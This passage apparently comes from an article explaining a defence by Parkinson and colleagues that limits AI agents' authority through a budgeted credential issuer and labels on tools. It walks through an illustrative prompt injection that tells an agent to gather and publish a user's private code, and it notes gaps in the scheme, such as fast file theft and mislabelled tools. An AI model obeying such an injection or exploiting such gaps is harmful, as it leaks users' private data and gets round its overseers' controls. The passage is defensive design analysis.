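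In a second example, an injection tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private projects before its budget is too low to borrow more, but the issuer refuses to let it publish anything. Both examples are calculations with illustrative settings, and Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether models respond to the prices. The limits hold even if models ignore the prices, as long as every route to the user's resources goes through the issuer. The budget restricts how much authority a captured agent holds and for how long, but stealing a file may take only seconds.

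The ban on dangerous combinations also depends on correct labels. If someone labels a tool as having no outside connection when it has one, the issuer may allow a combination it is supposed to prevent. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a model could propose the labels and ordinary software could check them against the tool's declared rights and its code. If the agent wrote the tool, the declaration would also come from the agent, so only the check against the code would be independent.
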